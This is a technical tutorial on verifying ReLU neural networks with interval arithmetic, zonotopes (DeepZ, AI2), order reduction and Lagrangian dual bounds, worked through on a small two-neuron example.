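# Verifying neural networks with zonotopes and Lagrangian dual bounds

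## What a verifier must prove, and the ideas it uses

Neural network verification is the part of formal methods that proves mathematical statements about trained neural networks, typically that every input in some region produces an acceptable output. Testing cannot establish this because the region contains infinitely many inputs, so a verifier computes with the whole region at once. It usually has to find a guaranteed lower bound on one number, and the proof succeeds if that bound is above zero.

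Two families of methods compute such bounds with little computation. Set propagation uses simple geometric sets to enclose all the values that the neurons can take. These sets can be boxes or zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes that also capture how neurons vary together. Lagrangian methods turn the constraints of an optimisation problem into penalties and obtain a bound from the easier problem that results. Some verifiers combine the two. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to illustrate the main ideas.

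### The network and the property

A feedforward network computes its output one layer at a time. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, describes a layer by a weight matrix W, a bias vector b and an activation function. The layer multiplies the previous layer's output vector by W and adds b to get the pre-activations z, then applies the activation function to z to get the activations a. The hidden layers of a ReLU network apply the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to each entry separately; the last layer usually leaves z as it is. Since a ReLU is linear on either side of zero, the whole network is a piecewise linear function, whose graph consists of flat pieces that meet along creases. One of Bollig's examples uses three hidden neurons to compute the larger of two numbers, x1 and x2, as ReLU(x1 - x2) + ReLU(x2) - ReLU(-x2).

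Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, which describes a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, define a safety property using a set X of inputs of interest and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The property holds exactly when the network maps every point of X into Y. For a controller, engineers can often write both sets down. For example, one well-known property of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, is that the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays at or below 1,500 if an intruding aircraft is distant and much slower than one's own. For images they can't, because nobody can write down, say, the set of all pictures of a pedestrian. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, argues that specification is harder than verification.

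The usual solution is to prove local robustness around one input x0, such as a picture. Each entry of x0 may change by at most ε, so the allowed inputs form a box with one interval per entry. The network is locally robust if it assigns the same class to every input in the box. Albarghouthi's example is a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1.

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Let i be the class it picks at x0. The prediction cannot change anywhere in the box if, for every rival class j, the margin

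score of i - score of j

stays positive over the whole box. With ten digits that makes nine scalar problems, each of which asks for the sign of a minimum. Every margin is itself the output of a ReLU network, since subtraction is linear: subtract row j of the last weight matrix from row i, do the same with the biases, and leave the rest alone. It pays to subtract before computing any bounds. A verifier that bounded the two scores separately would have to compare the lowest score of i with the highest score of j, and these may belong to different inputs.

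The same reduction also applies to properties well beyond robustness. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) folds any Boolean combination of linear inequalities on the outputs into extra layers, so that the network outputs a single number f(x). The verification problem is then to decide whether the minimum of f over a given input box is positive.

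Here is the running example. The inputs x1 and x2 each lie in [-1, 1], and the network computes

z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 - x2,
a1 = ReLU(z1), a2 = ReLU(z2),
f = 2.5 - a1 - a2.

We can think of 2.5 as the score of the correct class and a1 + a2 as the score of the only other class. The verifier must prove that f is positive.

This example can be solved by hand because a1 + a2 is a convex function of the inputs, so its maximum over the square occurs at a corner. The corners (1, 1) and (1, -1) both give 2, and the other two give 0, so the true minimum of f is 0.5 and the property holds. This method relies on both output weights being negative. With mixed signs, or with a second hidden layer, f is in general neither convex nor concave, and checking the corners no longer proves the property.

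### What a bound proves

Suppose a verifier finds a guaranteed lower bound L on the minimum of f. If L is positive, f is positive everywhere in the box and the proof is complete. If L is negative, the property may be false or the bound may be loose. For the running network, -1.5 and -0.5 are both correct lower bounds, but neither is enough to determine whether the property holds.

Disproof requires a counterexample, which is an input in the box at which f is zero or negative. Evaluating f at any input in the box gives an upper bound on its minimum there. The network in the running example outputs 2.5 at (0, 0) and 0.5 at (1, 0), so no valid lower bound L can exceed 0.5.

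A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a property proved when it is false. It is *complete* if it settles every property, true or false, given enough time. A sound verifier that sometimes ends with "unknown" is *incomplete*. Soundness alone is cheap, of course: a program that answers "unknown" to every question is perfectly sound. What separates incomplete verifiers is how often they succeed and how long they take. (These definitions assume exact arithmetic. Computers round, and rounding errors can make a bound that is valid on paper invalid in practice.)

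*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes a trade-off between exact verifiers, which take exponential time, and relaxed ones, which are efficient but incomplete. The two kinds overlap, because many complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and runs an incomplete verifier on each. A tighter bound that is still quick to compute therefore improves incomplete verifiers and helps complete ones settle cases sooner.

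### Why exact verification is hard

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would give us one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

Bollig gives a proof that uses only a few neurons per step. It starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem: given a list of clauses such as "X1 or X2 or X3", where some variables may carry a "not", is there a choice of true and false that satisfies every clause? Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then the expression

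1 - ReLU(1 - r1 - r2 - r3)

equals 0 when r1, r2 and r3 are all 0, and equals 1 otherwise, which is exactly the clause. A variable with a "not" enters as 1 - r. Adding up k clauses gives an output that reaches k only if all of them hold. The inputs are real numbers, though, and could cheat by taking values such as 0.4. So Bollig adds one more output per variable, ReLU(r - 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 - r) - 0.5, which is zero only at r = 0 and r = 1. Whether the network can reach k with all these extra outputs at zero is now the same question as whether the formula has a solution.

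Katz and colleagues claimed NP-completeness in *Reluplex* (2017), which presented an early exact solver for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange found flaws in the proof and repaired them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). To show membership in NP, Katz and colleagues guess a counterexample and run the network on it, but they don't bound how many digits the guessed input might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which side of zero each pre-activation falls on. With those choices fixed, the network is linear, so linear programming (minimising a linear function under linear constraints) can, in polynomial time, find a suitable input or show that there is none.

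This repair also shows that verification is hard because it requires choosing among combinations of sides, and a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n of them. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time. The running example was so easy because its network has only four combinations.

Verification remains hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, as Sälzer and Lange prove. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for these networks over any input set that contains an open set, which includes every box with nonzero width in each direction. Approximation can be hard too. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies ReLU networks only four neurons wide that run repeatedly on their own output, and shows that approximating the worst-case output to within a certain fixed error is NP-hard.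 So a fast verifier can guarantee that its bound is valid, but it is very unlikely that any fast verifier could also guarantee a close bound for all networks. These are worst-case results, so a particular trained network may still be easy to verify.

### Following sets through the layers

Abstract interpretation is a general method for computing with sets of values instead of single values. Albarghouthi traces it to a 1977 paper by Cousot and Cousot on analyzing computer programs. The method starts with an abstract domain, a family of sets simple enough to store and manipulate. The simplest choice is boxes, each described by a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. For any such description S, γ(S) is the set of points it describes.

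Each layer f then needs an abstract transformer f#, a rule that takes a description of the values before the layer and returns a description of the values after it. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) states the condition for such a rule to be sound:

f(γ(S)) ⊆ γ(f#(S)) for every S.

In words, the set that comes out must contain every value that the layer can really produce. It may contain others.

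Soundness survives composition. Let g be the next layer, with its own sound transformer g#. Then

1. f(γ(S)) ⊆ γ(f#(S)), and applying g to both sides gives g(f(γ(S))) ⊆ g(γ(f#(S)));
2. g(γ(f#(S))) ⊆ γ(g#(f#(S))), because g# is sound, and so g(f(γ(S))) ⊆ γ(g#(f#(S))).

Repeating the argument covers any number of layers, so each transformer needs only one soundness proof, whatever network uses it. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) automates this proof with a tool that checks a transformer on a small symbolic network representing every network to which the transformer could apply.

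For boxes, the transformers are the rules of interval arithmetic. A weighted sum is lowest when every term is lowest, so its lower limit uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. ReLU never decreases, so it maps [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. Lemesle and colleagues note that this takes about two operations for each one in the original network.

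In the running network, x1 and x2 lie in [-1, 1], so z1 and z2 each lie in [-2, 2]. After the ReLU, a1 and a2 each lie in [0, 2]. The output is therefore at least 2.5 - 2 - 2 = -1.5. The true minimum is 0.5, so this bound is valid, but it is 2 too low and the proof fails.

This loss comes from treating z1 and z2 as if they varied independently. The individual intervals are exact, since z1 and z2 each reach both -2 and 2, and each activation fills [0, 2]. But z1 and z2 cannot both equal 2 at once. For z1 to equal 2, both inputs must be 1, and then z2 is 0. More generally, z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which never exceeds 2, whereas the box allows a sum of 4. The reachable points (z1, z2) form a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (-2, 0) and (0, -2). Its area is 8, and the box around it has area 16, so half of the box consists of combinations that no input produces.

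This is the lost dependency problem, which arises whenever two quantities share an input. Lemesle and colleagues give the simplest case: for x in [-1, 1], interval arithmetic evaluates x - x as [-2, 2]. Layers in a neural network repeatedly mix the same inputs, so the errors accumulate quickly. A zonotope can represent the diamond exactly, which is the main reason to prefer it to a box.

### Unstable neurons and the triangle relaxation

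Even if a verifier keeps the dependency between z1 and z2, it may still have to approximate the ReLU. Suppose it has computed that a neuron's pre-activation z lies in [l, u]. If l is at least 0, the ReLU outputs z unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it outputs zero. In both cases the ReLU is linear over the range, so the verifier loses no precision. Approximation is needed only if l is negative and u is positive, in which case the neuron is called *unstable*.

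The standard approximation comes from Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. Draw z on the horizontal axis and a on the vertical axis. The graph of the ReLU runs along the horizontal axis from (l, 0) to the origin, then turns and climbs the diagonal to (u, u). Now join the two ends with a straight line. The result is a triangle, and three inequalities describe it:

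a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l).

This triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph. Its error is largest at z = 0, where the true activation is 0 but the upper line a = u(z - l)/(u - l) allows anything up to -ul/(u - l). A narrower range [l, u] gives a thinner triangle, so the quality of the relaxation depends on the bounds l and u.

With a triangle in place of every unstable ReLU, minimising f becomes a linear program. Its minimum is a valid lower bound, because the program admits everything the network can do and some things it cannot. In the running network l = -2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is a = (z + 2)/2. Adding the two lines gives

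a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2 + 4)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3,

and hence f ≥ -0.5. The linear program attains this value, for instance at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, by setting both activations to 1.5 when the network would really produce 1. That is a gain of 1 over intervals, since the program keeps the relation z1 + z2 = 2·x1, and it still falls short of a proof.

The ranges of the pre-activations are called *intermediate bounds*. Ehlers computes initial bounds with interval arithmetic, improves them by minimising and maximising each neuron's value with the linear program, and rebuilds the triangles from the new ranges. He also adds the description of a counterexample as a constraint, which makes the proof succeed for the running network. Suppose there were an input with f ≤ 0, so that a1 + a2 is at least 2.5. By the inequality above, x1 must then be at least 0.5, so neither z1 nor z2 can fall below -0.5. Over the range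 [-0.5, 2] the upper line is a = 0.8z + 0.4. Adding the two lines now gives a1 + a2 ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4, which contradicts the assumption, so there is no counterexample and f is positive.

This requires solving two linear programs for every hidden neuron in every round, which quickly becomes the bottleneck in a large network. De Palma and colleagues report that verifiers typically use fast propagation for the hidden layers and save the slower relaxation for the output.

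Triangle relaxations are also limited because each one treats a single neuron in isolation. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the relaxed problem exactly on image classifiers. The exact solutions did not significantly narrow the gap between the results of faster relaxed verifiers and those of an attack that searches for counterexamples. Relaxing the whole network jointly would close the gap in principle, but *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) points out that computing the tightest such relaxation is no easier than solving the original problem.

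### Weak duality

Linear programs for real networks are large, and general-purpose solvers are slow on them. Duality offers another way to get a bound, one that does not require solving anything to the end. The case x - x from above is enough to show how it works. Give the two occurrences of x separate names, v and w, and consider the problem

minimise v - w, subject to v = w, with v and w in [-1, 1].

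The answer is plainly 0. Dropping the constraint v = w gives -2, at v = -1 and w = 1, which is the answer of interval arithmetic. The Lagrangian approach also drops the constraint but charges for breaking it: choose a number μ, the multiplier, and minimise

v - w + μ(w - v)

over all v and w in [-1, 1], equal or not. The expression equals (1 - μ)(v - w), and v - w ranges over [-2, 2], so the minimum is

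d(μ) = -2|1 - μ|.

This is the dual function. At μ = 0 it gives -2, the interval bound again. It rises to -1 at μ = 0.5 and to 0, the true minimum, at μ = 1, then falls to -4 at μ = 3.

No value of μ gives a number above 0, for a reason that holds in general. Wherever v = w, the penalty is zero and the new objective equals the old one. The penalised problem therefore includes every permitted pair at its original value, along with many other pairs, so its minimum cannot be higher than the original minimum. The dual function is thus a lower bound on the true minimum for any multiplier, though a poor multiplier makes the bound loose. This result is called weak duality. For an inequality constraint, it also requires the multiplier to have the right sign, so that the penalty never raises the objective at a permitted point.

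For neural networks, the constraints are the equations that link each layer to the next, and Lagrangian decomposition copies each layer's variables much as v and w copy x. ReLU constraints make the problem nonconvex, so even the best multipliers may give a bound below the true minimum. De Palma and colleagues, drawing on Salman and colleagues, explain that many fast propagation methods evaluate a dual function at one particular choice of multipliers. These multipliers take a single backward pass through the network to compute, but they are usually not the best ones. A verifier can improve the bound by adjusting them step by step, and it can stop after any step because the current multipliers already give a valid bound.

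## Propagating a zonotope through a network

Stretching a point along a few directions produces a zonotope. In the notation of Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022), in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*, the paper that introduced the verifier ZonoDual,

Z(c, E) = {c + Ey : every entry of y lies in [-1, 1]}.

The vector c is the centre, the columns of the matrix E are the generators, and the entries of y are the noise symbols, which we write as ε1, ε2 and so on. An ε without a subscript still means the size of an input perturbation.

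Albarghouthi draws an example zonotope with centre (2, 3). The generator (1, 1) stretches the centre into a line segment from (1, 2) to (3, 4). The generator (0, 1) then shifts every point of the segment up or down by as much as 1, so the segment sweeps out a parallelogram. In the plane, each further generator in a new direction adds another pair of parallel sides. A box is a zonotope in which every generator points along an axis.

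Each row of c and E describes one neuron as a constant plus multiples of the noise symbols. Two neurons whose rows contain the same symbol vary together, which is how a zonotope keeps the dependency that a box loses. In the running network, x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, so

z1 = ε1 + ε2, z2 = ε1 - ε2.

The centre is (0, 0) and the generators are (1, 1) and (1, -1). This zonotope is exactly the diamond of reachable pre-activations.

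Albarghouthi credits Girard with introducing the zonotope domain in 2005 to check systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to apply it to neural networks.

### Affine maps, sums and minima

The affine part of a layer maps the zonotope Z(c, E) exactly to the zonotope Z(Wc + b, WE), because W(c + Ey) + b = (Wc + b) + (WE)y. The noise symbols stay the same, so terms that should cancel do cancel. For example, if x = ε1, then x - x = ε1 - ε1 = 0, whereas interval arithmetic gives [-2, 2].

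The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other. For zonotopes, we add the centres and put the generator matrices side by side:

Z(c1, E1) ⊕ Z(c2, E2) = Z(c1 + c2, [E1 | E2]).

Since each matrix keeps its own noise symbols, this operation treats the two sets as independent. The ReLU step below uses it to add fresh uncertainty to a zonotope. To add two neurons of the same network, we add their rows instead, because the Minkowski sum would lose the dependence between them. For example, the Minkowski sum of the ranges of x and -x is again [-2, 2], even though x + (-x) is always 0.

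The last operation is finding the minimum of a linear function a·z over a zonotope. At the point c + Ey the function equals a·c + (aE)·y. Every noise symbol can move freely between -1 and 1, so we set it to -1 where the matching entry of aE is positive and to 1 where that entry is negative. The result is

min a·z = a·c - ‖aE‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The maximum is a·c + ‖aE‖₁. Jordan and colleagues print a plus sign in their formula for the minimum, which must be a slip. With a plus sign, the minimum over the interval [-1, 1] would be 1, and a verifier that used this formula would accept false properties. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, state the range with the correct signs.

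To bound z1 + z2 in the running network, we take a = (1, 1). Then aE = (2, 0), and the sum lies in [-2, 2]. This interval is exact.

### The DeepZ transformer for ReLU

If a stable neuron's range [l, u] has l ≥ 0, its row stays as it is, and if u ≤ 0, its row becomes zero. For an unstable neuron, no zonotope captures the ReLU exactly. The usual approximation comes from *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018), which presents a verifier called DeepZ.

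Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so DeepZ cannot use the triangle relaxation. It instead uses a parallelogram on the same axes, with vertical sides at z = l and z = u and two sides of slope λ.

Choose any λ between 0 and 1. The line a = λz then lies on or below the graph of the ReLU and touches it at the origin, so it can serve as the bottom side. The top side must clear the graph everywhere, so we need the largest value of the gap ReLU(z) - λz:

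- for negative z the gap is -λz, which is largest at z = l, where it equals -λl;
- for positive z the gap is (1 - λ)z, which is largest at z = u, where it equals (1 - λ)u.

The height of the parallelogram is therefore the larger of -λl and (1 - λ)u, and its area is that height times the width u - l. As λ grows, -λl rises and (1 - λ)u falls, so the area is smallest where the two are equal. Solving -λl = (1 - λ)u gives

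λ = u/(u - l),

and the height becomes -ul/(u - l). The middle of the parallelogram runs half a height above the bottom side. With

μ = -ul/(2(u - l)),

the new row for the neuron is

a = λz + μ + μ·ε_new,

where ε_new is a noise symbol that no other neuron has used yet.

This is sound because, for any input that produces the value z, the gap ReLU(z) - λz lies between 0 and 2μ, so some ε_new in [-1, 1] makes the right-hand side equal to ReLU(z). The old noise symbols keep their values, so we can do this for every neuron in the layer at once. The resulting zonotope therefore contains every vector of activations the layer can produce.

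For a whole layer, let Λ be the diagonal matrix of the slopes, with 1 for neurons that are always active and 0 for neurons that are always inactive. Let m be the vector of the offsets μ, with 0 for stable neurons. The transformer maps Z(c, E) to

Z(Λc + m, [ΛE | diag(m)]),

which scales the old zonotope, shifts it, and adds a box of errors as a Minkowski sum. In their appendix, Jordan and colleagues write the new centre as Λc and leave out the shift m. Their formula is unsound as printed. For the first hidden neuron of the running network it gives activations in [-1.5, 1.5], although the input (1, 1) produces 2. A verifier built on it would declare 1.75 - a1 positive everywhere, when in fact this expression equals -0.25 at (1, 1).

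The top side of the parallelogram coincides with the upper line of the triangle relaxation. The parallelogram has area -ul, twice that of the triangle. Setting λ = 0 gives the box of interval arithmetic, with area u(u - l). For l = -2 and u = 2, the areas are 2 for the triangle, 4 for the parallelogram and 8 for the box.

A small area for each neuron does not guarantee the best bound on the output, since other slopes are also sound and may suit a particular property better. Singh and colleagues mention minimising the volume of the whole output zonotope instead, but they reject this because it would take too much computation and a verifier could no longer treat the neurons one by one.

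### The running network

Both hidden neurons range over [-2, 2], so λ = 2/4 = 0.5 and μ = 4/8 = 0.5. The transformer gives

a1 = 0.5 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε2 + 0.5ε3,
a2 = 0.5 + 0.5ε1 - 0.5ε2 + 0.5ε4,

and adding the rows gives

a1 + a2 = 1 + ε1 + 0.5ε3 + 0.5ε4.

The ε2 terms cancel. The absolute values of the remaining coefficients sum to 2, so a1 + a2 lies in [-1, 3] and f = 2.5 - a1 - a2 is at least -0.5. This improves on the interval bound of -1.5 but does not prove that f is positive.

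This bound also equals the one from the linear program with triangles, which generally takes far more computation. The two bounds are equal because bounding f here requires only an upper limit on each activation, and the triangle and the parallelogram have the same upper line.

The remaining error comes from ε3 and ε4, which depend on the input in the real network but vary freely in the zonotope. The bound of 3 requires both to equal 1, which puts both neurons on the top sides of their parallelograms. The ReLU meets the top side only at z = -2 and z = 2. But when z1 is at either of these values, z2 is 0, so the correct value of ε4 is -1.

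The lower end of the zonotope's range, -1, is worse than the interval result. Interval arithmetic places a1 + a2 in [0, 4], and a sum of two ReLUs cannot be negative. The zonotope includes negative values because the bottom side of the parallelogram, a = λz, drops below zero for negative z. For a common slope λ, the two bottom sides add up to λ(z1 + z2) = 2λ·x1, so the lower end is -2λ. A slope of 0 would raise the lower end to 0, but it would also raise the upper end to 4. If the property were that a1 + a2 + 0.5 is positive, interval arithmetic would prove it and DeepZ would not. Neither method is always better, so some verifiers combine boxes with zonotopes.

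Athavale and colleagues use nearly the same network as an example, with inputs in [0, 1]. It shows how much a stable neuron helps. Now x1 = 0.5 + 0.5ε1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5ε2, so z1 ranges over [0, 2] and passes through its ReLU unchanged. Only z2, which ranges over [-1, 1], needs a new symbol. Its slope is 0.5 and its offset is 0.25, which gives

a1 + a2 = 1.25 + 0.75ε1 + 0.25ε2 + 0.25ε3

and a range of [0, 2.5]. The true range is [0, 2]. Athavale and colleagues use an offset of 0.5 where DeepZ's formula gives 0.25, and they arrive at [0, 3]. Their range is valid, because the larger offset only makes the parallelogram taller, but it is looser than it needs to be.

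### Sigmoid and tanh

DeepZ also handles the S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh. The slope of such a function f rises to a peak and then falls, so over [l, u] it is smallest at one of the two ends. DeepZ takes this smallest slope as λ:

λ = min(f′(l), f′(u)).

The difference f(z) - λz then never decreases on [l, u], so it stays between f(l) - λl and f(u) - λu. The middle of this interval gives the shift and half its width gives the new generator:

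a = λz + μ1 + μ2·ε_new,
μ1 = (f(u) + f(l) - λ(u + l))/2,
μ2 = (f(u) - f(l) - λ(u - l))/2.

For a sigmoid on [-2, 2], this is about 0.105z + 0.5 + 0.171ε_new. It ranges from f(l) to f(u), the same limits that interval arithmetic gives, so there is no loss at the lower end as there is with a ReLU. But a sigmoid is not linear on either side of zero, so every neuron with a range of nonzero width needs a new noise symbol.

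### The slower transformer in AI2

AI2, an earlier verifier by Gehr and colleagues, treats the ReLU differently. It processes the neurons of a layer one at a time. For each neuron, it cuts the zonotope in two at z = 0, keeps the positive part as it is, sets the neuron to zero in the negative part, and encloses both parts in a single new zonotope.

Both the cutting and the joining can add points. Half of a zonotope is usually not a zonotope, so AI2 has to enclose each half in a slightly larger one. In an example from the paper, the first neuron's pre-activation is 0.5ε1 + ε2 - 0.5ε3. To keep the part where it is at least zero, AI2 narrows the range of ε2 from [-1, 1] to [0, 1]. This covers all the points that it should, but also some where the pre-activation is negative, such as ε1 = -1, ε2 = 0, ε3 = 1. These points remain until the end of the computation, so AI2 cannot show that the neuron's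 output is nonnegative, even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

AI2 can reduce the loss from joining by keeping several zonotopes at once, up to a fixed limit. When it exceeds the limit, it repeatedly merges the two zonotopes whose bounding boxes have the closest centres. Gehr and colleagues tested limits between 2 and 128 and proved stronger robustness properties than with a single zonotope, though a higher limit means more zonotopes to propagate.

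AI2 was still a large step in scale. Gehr and colleagues used it to prove that some convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons were robust to pixel brightening. On networks with at least 1,200 neurons, it took a few minutes, while the exact solver Reluplex took hours. Singh and colleagues kept the zonotopes but replaced AI2's ReLU transformer, which they considered slow and imprecise because of the join. Their replacement, DeepZ's transformer, takes time proportional to the number of noise symbols for each neuron.

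### DeepZ's tests

Singh and colleagues compared three verifiers, DeepZ, AI2 and Fast-Lin, on a network with 610 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Fast-Lin bounds a ReLU network with linear functions. Each pixel could change by up to ε, which ranged from 0.005 to 0.03. DeepZ proved as many properties as Fast-Lin and was up to 2.5 times as fast, while AI2 was slower than both and much less precise. A fourth verifier, based on duality, exceeded the ten-minute time limit in every run.

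They then tested DeepZ on larger networks, using the first 100 test images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Singh and colleagues report these results for their largest networks:

| Network | Hidden units | ε | Properties proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
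| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST, residual | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

These were strong results for 2018, but Singh and colleagues had trained every network in the table with DiffAI, a method that makes networks easier to verify. The results therefore do not show that DeepZ could verify 97% of properties on other networks of that size. The CIFAR-10 row also shows that size is not the main obstacle. DeepZ took only 39 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 but proved just half of the properties, even though the perturbation was less than a tenth as large as in the MNIST tests.

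The tests also covered sigmoid and tanh activations. On an MNIST convolutional network with 4,804 hidden units and ε = 0.1, DeepZ proved 82% of the properties with sigmoid and 33% with tanh.

### Why the number of generators grows

In the three MNIST rows for 34,688 units, the running time rises from 5 to 17 seconds as ε grows, although the network stays the same. A larger perturbation widens the pre-activation ranges, so more of them contain zero. Each unstable neuron adds one noise symbol, and hence one column to E, which the verifier must carry through all later layers.

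Propagating a zonotope with m generators through an affine layer requires multiplying the weight matrix W by the centre and by each generator. This takes about as much computation as running the layer on m + 1 ordinary inputs, compared with two for interval arithmetic.

One of the MNIST networks in DeepZ's tests has six layers of 500 neurons. The input box has 784 generators, one per pixel. If every neuron in the first five layers were unstable, 3,284 generators would reach the sixth. The matrix E would hold 500 × 3,284 numbers, or about 1.6 million, and passing the zonotope through the layer's weights would take more than 3,000 times as much arithmetic as evaluating the layer once. In practice many neurons are stable, so there are fewer generators. But the number of generators never falls on its own, because a linear layer can shrink a generator without removing it.

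Jordan and colleagues list this growth as a limitation of ZonoDual, which has to work with the generators of every hidden layer many times.

### Order reduction

A verifier can replace a zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators. This is called order reduction, because a zonotope's order is its number of generators divided by its number of dimensions. The replacement is always sound, since the new set contains the old one, but it may lose precision.

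The standard method is Girard's. *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes it in a form that ranks generators by length. For a zonotope in n dimensions and a limit of k generators:

1. Sort the generators by length and keep the k - n longest.
2. Take the absolute value of every entry of the remaining generators, and add the results up to get a vector r with one entry per dimension.
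3. Replace the remaining generators with n new ones. The i-th new generator has r_i in position i and zeros elsewhere.

The discarded generators can never move a point by more than r_i in dimension i, so the new box covers everything that they covered.

Consider the activations of the running network. Their zonotope has centre (0.5, 0.5) and the generators

(0.5, 0.5), (0.5, -0.5), (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5).

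Suppose we allow only three generators. Two must form the box, so we can keep one old generator. The two longest, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, -0.5), have equal length, and the method has no rule for choosing between them. Whichever we keep, the absolute values of the other three old generators add up to (1, 1), so the new generators are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

If we keep (0.5, -0.5), its two entries cancel in a1 + a2. The sum is then 1 plus two new noise symbols, so it still lies in [-1, 3]. We have one fewer generator, and f is still at least -0.5. If we keep (0.5, 0.5) instead, it adds 1 to the radius of the sum's range, on top of the 2 from the box. The range grows to [-2, 4], and the lower bound on f falls back to -1.5, the value from interval arithmetic.

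What matters, then, is what the next layer does with each generator. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, turn this into a formula. If M is the matrix that comes next, the cost of boxing a generator g is

‖ |M| |g| ‖₁ - ‖Mg‖₁,

where |M| and |g| contain the absolute values of the entries. For M = (1, 1) the cost of boxing (0.5, 0.5) is 1 - 1 = 0, and the cost of boxing (0.5, -0.5) is 1 - 0 = 1. The formula therefore picks the choice that preserved the bound on f.

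An alternative to boxing, from Scott and colleagues, picks n generators that form a basis, writes each surplus generator as a combination of them, and lengthens the basis generators enough to cover the surplus. In the example, we can take (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, -0.5) as the basis. The generator (0.5, 0) is half of the first plus half of the second, and (0, 0.5) is half of the first minus half of the second. Each basis generator therefore doubles in length, to (1, 1) and (1, -1). Only these two generators remain, and a1 + a2 still lies in [-1, 3], but the range of each activation alone widens from [-1, 2] to [-1.5, 2.5].

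RAZeR chooses between boxing and absorbing separately for each surplus generator. Krsmanović and colleagues tested it on eleven problems about the motion of nonlinear systems. It gave tighter sets than the best of four fixed methods on almost all of them and took about 10% longer on average. They also name neural network verification as a use for RAZeR, but these experiments do not measure how much it would help there. An earlier paper, *Robust explicit model predictive control for hybrid linear systems with parameter uncertainties* (2023), gives some reason for caution. It compared seven reduction methods on a model of a pendulum that can hit a wall and found that the error in volume depended more on the shape of the sets than on the method.

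Frequent boxing can loosen the bounds considerably, even if each step seems to add little error. A box has sides parallel to the axes, but the next layer tilts it, and the next reduction has to enclose the tilted box in a larger upright one. In the running network, the box around the diamond has twice the diamond's area. Repeating this in every layer would double the excess each time. A verifier that boxed all its generators after every layer would be doing interval arithmetic.

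Jordan and colleagues report that, for ZonoDual, quick order reduction methods can halve the number of generators with only a marginal loss in the final bounds, but stronger compression takes much more work. They left order reduction out of the version of the algorithm they present.

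## Choosing an abstract domain

Order reduction lowers the amount of computation zonotopes need but loses some precision. Switching to another abstract domain can make the same tradeoff. The choice depends on which relations between neurons a domain can store, which operations it handles exactly, and how fast the required computation grows with the network.

Intervals lose precision when a layer adds related quantities, while zonotopes lose it at unstable ReLUs. Other domains either bound the ReLU differently or store more than linear relations.

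### Linear bounds and back-substitution

ERAN, a verification toolbox from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, includes both DeepZ and DeepPoly, a domain from 2019. DeepPoly encloses each neuron between two linear functions of the previous layer and uses no noise symbols. For a pre-activation, both functions are the weighted sum that defines it. For an unstable ReLU, the upper function is the upper line of the triangle relaxation, and the lower function is either a = 0 or a = z. The region between the lines has area u(u - l)/2 with a = 0 and -l(u - l)/2 with a = z. By default, DeepPoly chooses the lower function that gives the smaller area. CROWN, a method from 2018, works in much the same way.

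DeepPoly then works backwards from the quantity it has to bound. This is back-substitution. For the lower bound on f in the running network, it goes as follows:

1. Start from f = 2.5 - a1 - a2. Both activations have negative coefficients, so replace each with its upper line, (z + 2)/2. This gives f ≥ 0.5 - 0.5·z1 - 0.5·z2. (An activation with a positive coefficient would need its lower line.)
2. Replace z1 with x1 + x2 and z2 with x1 - x2. The x2 terms cancel, leaving f ≥ 0.5 - x1.
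3. Only inputs remain, so take the worst one, x1 = 1. The bound is f ≥ -0.5.

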